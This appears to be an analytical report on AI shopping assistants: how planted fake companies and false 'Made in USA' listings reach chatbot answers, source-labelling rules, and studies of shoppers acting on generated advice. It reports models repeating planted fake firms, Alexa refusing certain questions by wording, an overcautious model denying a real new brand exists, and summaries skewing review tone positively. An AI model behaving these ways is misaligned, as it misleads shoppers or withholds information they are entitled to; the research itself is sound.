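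The table gives the share of answers that listed the invented company under two prompts. One told the models they could use the search results, and the other told them to recommend only providers they were confident existed.

| Model | May use the results | Only if confident it exists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94–100% | 78% |
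| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65% | 0–4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 0–4% |

The models got these invented companies from the search results. The researchers chose another invented name and left it out of every search result, and it appeared in none of the 6,048 answers. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about 12 invented companies without supplying any pages, and in 48 tries it never claimed to recognize one. A quote-only system given the same six results would therefore have had the same problem, unless it could reject the fake.

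ConsumerAffairs reports that Claude Fable 5 consistently identified the company as unverifiable, but by Fractl's figures the model listed the company in almost a third of its answers. Fable 5 was the newest model tested, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. All nine models recommended small real companies 85% to 100% of the time under the same conditions, so the more cautious models were not rejecting every obscure name.

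The researchers supplied the search results, so these rates do not measure how often a planted page reaches a live chatbot. The companies provided services such as online storage and were not shops. Fractl sells tools to companies that want to appear in AI answers. It discloses this conflict of interest and has published its data.

Planted text reaches live services. ProPublica describes a registered company whose entire website appeared to be fictional, including the company's history and job advertisements. According to the website, the company had won an industry award, and Google's AI Overview named it among the award's "recent notable recipients".

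### "Made in USA" on Amazon and Walmart

False claims also appear in the listings of real products. Meyer and Harris (2026), in *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, tested Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky on products whose title or listing included "Made in USA" but whose listing also gave the origin as another country or just "imported". They report that such contradictions appear to be common on both sites. The assistants could often detect the mismatch when asked, but shoppers got no warning, and the retailers were not using that ability to crack down on the listings, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud*.

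Weisbaum explains in *Want to Buy Made-in-the-USA Products?* that under the American standard, a product must be "all or virtually all" made in the United States to carry the "Made in USA" label. A mismatch between that claim and the listing's origin field is good reason to doubt the claim but doesn't prove fraud, since the seller could have filled in the field wrongly.

A small change in wording could determine whether Alexa answered a shopper's question. When researchers asked for products "made in the USA", Alexa replied that it didn't have access to that information, but when they asked for products "in USA", it produced a list (Baratta, 2026). The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute got the same result, according to PPC Land. Alexa readily listed products made in China.

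Meyer and Harris conclude that Amazon blocks these questions, and that both assistants described the lack of action as a business decision. These generated explanations are weak evidence of either company's intentions. Sparky told the Journal's institute that an earlier refusal would have been "overly cautious". Amazon denies withholding the information and says that product pages show the country of origin when sellers provide it. Lina Khan, who co-founded the research centre that published the report, chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, when it sued Amazon in 2023.

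For listings like these, a quote-only system would mislead the shopper if it copied only the title. Copying the origin field would inform them, and copying both would reveal the contradiction. Exact copying also doesn't stop an assistant from declining to answer, because the retailer decides what its software may quote.

### Choosing and labelling sources

A quote-only system can keep out most fake shops by using a closed list of sources that people have approved. The list has to be more specific than a set of well-known websites, because one that admitted all of Reddit and Medium would have admitted two of the three false stories about Xarumei. People also need to recheck the approved web addresses regularly, in case a shop has closed and someone else has bought its address.

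A strict list also excludes honest newcomers. In the Ahrefs experiment, Claude never used Xarumei's website and answered every question by saying that the brand did not exist. It stated no false details, but a customer of a real new company would have learned nothing from such answers.

Each quotation also needs a date. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* reports that when the agency asked AI models what people say about working with it, most mentioned high turnover among account managers. Seer traced this to one client's review from 2018. The label "One client, 2018" would have helped a reader give the complaint its proper weight. The law firm Reed Smith warns that old reseller pages and pages for discontinued products can keep feeding AI answers for as long as they stay online. A price needs the date when the software last copied it, and a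 test verdict needs the date when the laboratory ran the test.

When the software names the speaker, it only has to guarantee that the speaker made the claim. "These boots are made in the USA" is false if a factory abroad made them, but "The seller says these boots are made in the USA" is still true. The software also has to identify the speaker correctly. A fake Stüssy shop will call itself Stüssy, so the name in the label should come from the approved list, not the page.

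Finally, the system needs rules for sources that disagree. Always trusting a company's own website would have defeated the planted stories about Xarumei, but it would also have let through the award that ProPublica found on a fictional website. It makes more sense to choose the source according to the type of fact. A shop could start with rules like these:

| Product fact | What to quote | If sources disagree |
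|---|---|---|
| Price or stock | The seller's own feed | Use the seller's latest figure and show its date |
| Specification | The manufacturer's data sheet | Show both figures with their sources |
| Country of origin | The title and the origin field together | Show a fixed warning |
| Performance | Independent tests | Show each result with the laboratory's name |
| Whether a shop is official | The brand's own list of sellers | Do not link to the shop |

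### Answers from a test laboratory

Consumer Reports applies the closed list strictly. According to its *AskCR*, the assistant bases answers on the organisation's own research and product data, and covers only the categories and products that its experts have examined. It does not just quote this material but replies in plain language, with links to relevant articles. Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation* calls these replies "generative answers". Because a model writes them, they can still misstate a test result. Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* describes how staff graded answers to almost 400 questions before each release of an earlier version.

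An assistant that quotes seller listings repeats the seller's praise, which for CHOICE's robot vacuum would have hidden a poor test result. But it could give the HX-4410's battery life, price and return period on the day the product goes on sale, when AskCR would have nothing to report about it.

By June 2026, Consumer Reports' AskCR had answered more than two million questions and had added products not tested in the organisation's laboratories, along with data from partners such as SkinSAFE, a skin-care service developed with Mayo Clinic dermatologists (Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR*). Each partner widens AskCR's coverage but also adds a source whose accuracy Consumer Reports has to vouch for. AskCR now also shows product cards with laboratory ratings. If software copies those ratings directly from the test data, the cards amount to quote-only answers beside generated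 ones.

### Conflicts that copying cannot report

A model that writes its own sentences can compare sources and point out conflicts between them, which copying alone cannot do. When asked, Alexa and Sparky could point out that a product's title contradicted its country of origin, although no page in the shop's catalogue says so. In Fractl's experiment, Claude Fable 5's answer advised caution about one real company's ranking because the praise for it came from a single review, whereas a system that only copied would have displayed the praise.

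Some evidence suggests that current chatbots handle false claims well on other subjects. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and the rating company NewsGuard wrote, based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly resisted the stories, although some search-engine summaries deserved more caution. However, false political stories often prompt published corrections, and a small fake shop may never prompt any.

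Comparing sources can also mislead a model. Gemini accepted the Medium article about Xarumei, and Makosiewicz thinks it did so because the article corrected obvious falsehoods, which made it look like real journalism. Podqi's results suggest that chatbots rarely warn about a bad shop unless asked.

A quote-only system can make some of the same judgements without letting a model write. For "Made in USA", ordinary software could compare the title with the origin field and, if they conflict, display a warning that a person wrote in advance above both quotations. For less obvious conflicts, a model could decide whether two passages disagree, and the software could display another prewritten warning. The shopper would lose the specific explanation that Fable 5 gave, but generated text could not introduce new errors.

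The model's judgement would still affect which companies the shopper sees. When Fractl told models to recommend only providers they were confident existed, some mid-range models also became reluctant to list little-known real companies. A shop that used such a model to screen its sources would exclude some honest small sellers along with the fake ones.

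## What shoppers do with the answers

A false product fact harms a shopper only if they act on it. Several teams have tested how people use generated answers to choose products, though mostly in experiments where participants don't spend their own money. A few teams have followed real shoppers after they used a chatbot.

### Choosing a car with a language model or a search engine

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The correct choice was the SUV with more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) relative to its length. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a search engine built on Bing or a tool in which GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

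| Measure | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice where the model tended to err | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The language model halved the time without lowering accuracy on the routine choices. For the last choice, the researchers deliberately included a car that GPT-3.5 often got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier SUV look smaller. This is the same kind of error as quoting the headphones' 45 hours to someone who will have noise cancelling on.

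Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 chose the wrong car, and all 27 had received a wrong answer. Nobody who saw the oddly small figure asked about it again. The model's users still rated its results about as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's.

The error lowered the share of correct choices by 46 percentage points. If a tool made such an error in one comparison out of 25, the average loss would be just under two points, and shoppers would save nearly two minutes per comparison. Many people would accept that trade-off for headphones but not for a child's car seat.

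This experiment is only a rough comparison of source text with generated answers. The search group read text from web pages, but a search engine also shows several sources at once, and its users spent twice as long on each choice. A quote-only answer would probably have prevented most of the errors if it had copied both cargo figures, each with its seat position, but copying only the figure for raised seats would have misled people just as GPT-3.5 did.

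Participants received a flat $4 and no bonus for choosing correctly, so checking an answer took time without earning them anything. Someone about to spend their own money on a car has much more reason to check. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current chatbots would make this mistake less often, though people's willingness to accept a plausible number may have changed less.

### Marking doubtful figures

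In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the model's answers. All 120 participants used GPT-3 to choose one SUV from each of three pairs. Some saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. Others saw both the red numbers and the more probable ones in green.

On the choice where the model tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 2 of the 19 without colours asked a follow-up, compared with 15 of the 31 with colours. The colours made no clear difference to accuracy on the routine choices.

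Asking again was unusually effective in this set-up because the researchers had put the correct measurements in the model's input for every query except the first one about the last pair. A second query therefore usually corrected the error, but a real chatbot might repeat it. A model can also give a false number a high probability, and the software would then colour it green. Even with the colours, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong car.

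*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites similar evidence from housing, where showing people a model's confidence helped them judge when to trust its estimates.

A shop could base the warning on its sources instead of the model's probabilities. Software could compare each number in a generated answer with the retrieved pages and colour any number that doesn't appear there. That would flag an invented battery life without requiring the whole answer to be a quotation. It would not have flagged the wrong cargo space for the 4Runner, because a page that lists the cargo space for both seat positions contains the wrong figure as well as the right one.

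### Summaries that change a review's tone

A generated answer can also influence a purchase by changing how favourable a source sounds. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize individual news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

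*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the research, gives the figure as 26.5% and applies it to reviews, but it is an average over reviews and interviews. The results for each model, some of which Alessa and colleagues gave in their replies to peer reviewers, average about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

Some of these differences may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of cases (1 − 0.92²), even if no summary changed the tone. The rates of difference on reviews were 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. The errors probably aren't independent, because a review with mixed opinions is hard to label whether in full or in summary, so mislabelling is unlikely to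 explain all the differences.

The summaries did not consistently make the products sound better than the reviews did. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, which covers four of the models, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. Only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

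The researchers used summaries of this last kind to test the effect on buying. They recruited 70 people online and showed them products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. They chose the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary, compared with 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

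This is good evidence that a wrongly positive summary can persuade people, but not that summaries in general have anything like this effect, because the researchers picked ones that had gone wrong in the seller's favour. If 4% of summaries err this way and the others leave sales unchanged, the average increase would be about 1.3 percentage points (0.04 × 32). The summaries were also shorter than the reviews, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

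The paper's hallucination rate of 60.33% comes from a test in which models had to judge whether news stories from after their training were true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reports that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products.

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews and found that the summaries were more positive. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars.

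The method could exaggerate the overall gap between summaries and reviews. If 90% of a hotel's reviews scored 0.9 and 10% scored −0.9, the average would be 0.72, but a fair summary of what most guests thought might score about 0.9. This explains the gap less convincingly for hotels with middling ratings, where a fair summary should include plenty of complaints. Quan and Shen did not measure bookings.

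Quoting reviews exactly would not prevent a misleading tone. One review in the San Diego data began with "This is a fun, useful tablet for the price" and ended with the reviewer returning the tablet because 8 GB of storage was not enough. GPT-3.5's summary included the return. A quote-only answer that used just the opening sentence would have been exact but far more misleading than the summary. A shop could reduce this risk by showing the reviewer's star rating beside the quotation, or by having the model also quote the reviewer's final verdict.

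### What happens when shoppers notice an error

Most people who were given the wrong figure for cargo space kept trusting the tool because they hadn't noticed the error. A European study by Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues examined how people react to advice they recognize as wrong. It was published in August 2026 in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*, according to Nordqvist's *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (2026).

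The researchers first interviewed 25 people who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 English-speaking consumers in 15 countries a short description of an AI assistant recommending a product. The recommendation was accurate in some versions and hallucinated in others. Participants rated how badly the assistant had failed to meet their expectations, and the average was 4.48 for the hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 for the accurate one.

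People who felt more let down reported being more sceptical and checking more, and thought the assistant less competent. Those whose trust changed more were less willing to keep using the assistant or to buy the product, and more likely to criticize it to others. When the statistical model included this change in trust, the wrong recommendation had no significant direct link to any of these intentions.

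That result suggests that errors reduce the intention to buy by reducing trust, so they could still affect sales. The role of trust is uncertain, though, because the researchers randomized the recommendation and not the loss of trust. People who are already wary of AI might both lose trust more easily and be less willing to buy.

Some participants also saw a notice intended to make the system more transparent, but it did not significantly reduce their disappointment with a wrong recommendation. In the interviews, people generally preferred changes that would prevent another error to apologies and broad explanations. The researchers recommend RAG, statements of uncertainty and access to human help, but they did not compare these remedies. A quotation from a data sheet is much more specific than a general notice about an AI system, so the notice's failure is weak evidence about whether quotations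 would preserve trust.

Both this study and the San Diego one measured what people said they would do. A person who says "I would buy it" doesn't spend money, give up another product or live with the choice. They may also guess what the researchers expect. In an online shop, the same person sees the full price, looks at alternatives and often leaves without buying. Comparing two groups can still be informative because both face the same artificial situation, but the difference in sales may not be the same size.

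### Surveys about regret and blame

Surveys of past behaviour avoid invented scenarios but depend on memory and question wording. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a SmartCustomer survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI's advice on what to buy. Most respondents thought AI companies bear at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind recommendations. A buyer may regret a purchase because the chatbot got a fact wrong, the product didn't suit them or they spent too much. Exact quotations would help mainly with factual errors.

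The commerce platform Rithum and Retail Dive's studio surveyed 1,046 consumers in the United States and Britain for a report published in March 2026. In *When AI shares incorrect information, 58 percent of shoppers blame the brand*, Hendriksz reports that 58% said they trusted a brand or product less after a chatbot gave them wrong information. The headline describes this as blame, but shoppers can trust a product less just because they no longer know which specification is right. The survey also found that 16% said they abandoned the purchase. Both figures are self-reported. Rithum works with brands and retailers, so it benefits if they worry about their product data.

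In the same survey, 53% said they trusted AI tools as much as brands' own sites, and only 5% said they verified AI's information on a brand's website. More said they checked it with search engines (28%), friends and family (17%) or their own experience (17%). By contrast, RetailWire's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* (2026) reports an Idea Grove study in which 98% of consumers said they would look for confirmation elsewhere if AI recommended an unknown brand.

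These numbers are compatible because Rithum's 5% covers one place to check, while Idea Grove's 98% covers reviews, search rankings, press coverage and more, and only for unfamiliar brands. Neither shows how often people check a particular fact, such as the battery life of headphones from a brand they know.

### From the chatbot to the shop

Browsing records are better evidence of what people do after an answer. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the retailer in the past week, visits to a product within a day of the assistant naming it rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers.

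When people looked at product pages in the shop that day, they saw a product from their own answer 44% of the time. The researchers also matched each shopper with a similar answer given to someone else, and the overlap was only 1.5%. Assistants therefore seem to influence which products people look at, although some shoppers may already have had the product in mind when they asked.

Few of these visitors arrived through the assistant's link. After answers that recommended products, 89% of visits showed no sign of a referral from the assistant, and 54% followed a web search. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding fits Jake Moffatt's case, in which the chatbot linked to the correct policy but Moffatt relied on its reply.

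If most shoppers ignore the link, a quotation can help them only through the words on the screen. Worledge and colleagues found that people check exact quotations faster than paraphrases, but this saves time only for people who check. Showing "30 hours with it on" in the answer also helps shoppers who never open the data sheet. Many shoppers reach the product's page by another route and may see the right specification there before paying. Iannelli and Ai did not measure whether those visits corrected any errors.

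It is even harder to tell from conversations alone what people bought. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 real conversations about buying something from April 2023 to July 2025. The assistants offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 52 of them. Only 18 included a later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user explicitly committed to buying, reported a purchase or gave up the idea. Shoppers who get a useful answer usually have no reason to tell the chatbot what they bought.

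### An experiment on real purchases

Nobody has yet randomly assigned real shoppers to quote-only or generated answers and compared what they bought. Such an experiment would need the same products, search results and source pages for both groups. Otherwise, a difference in sales could come from better retrieval, as differences probably did in several comparisons of quoted and generated text.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue using either an AI shopping assistant or a search interface. Researchers could reuse much of this method, adding an assistant that only quotes product facts and letting participants spend real money.

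Sales alone would be a poor measure of success, because the San Diego results suggest that an inaccurate but flattering summary could lead to more sales than the original review. A retailer should also record returns and ask buyers a few weeks later whether the product matched its description and met their needs.

Generated advice might do better on the last of these measures. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) reports a randomized test in which 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias. One of these biases was the decoy effect, in which a poor option makes a similar but slightly better one look attractive. AI advice could reduce such biases, depending on the bias and the AI's design. A quote-only answer could list the exact price and features of each option but could not explain that one was a decoy.

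The experiment would have to be large. If one in 20 shoppers who ask a question buys the product, and 5% of buyers return it because it wasn't as described, there would be 2.5 such returns per 1,000 shoppers. If quotation lowered the return rate to 4%, there would be 2. A retailer would need about 140,000 shoppers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should count returns per shopper rather than per buyer, because the type of answer may also affect who buys. Flipkart's assistant has more than 5 million users a month, so it could reach that number in days.
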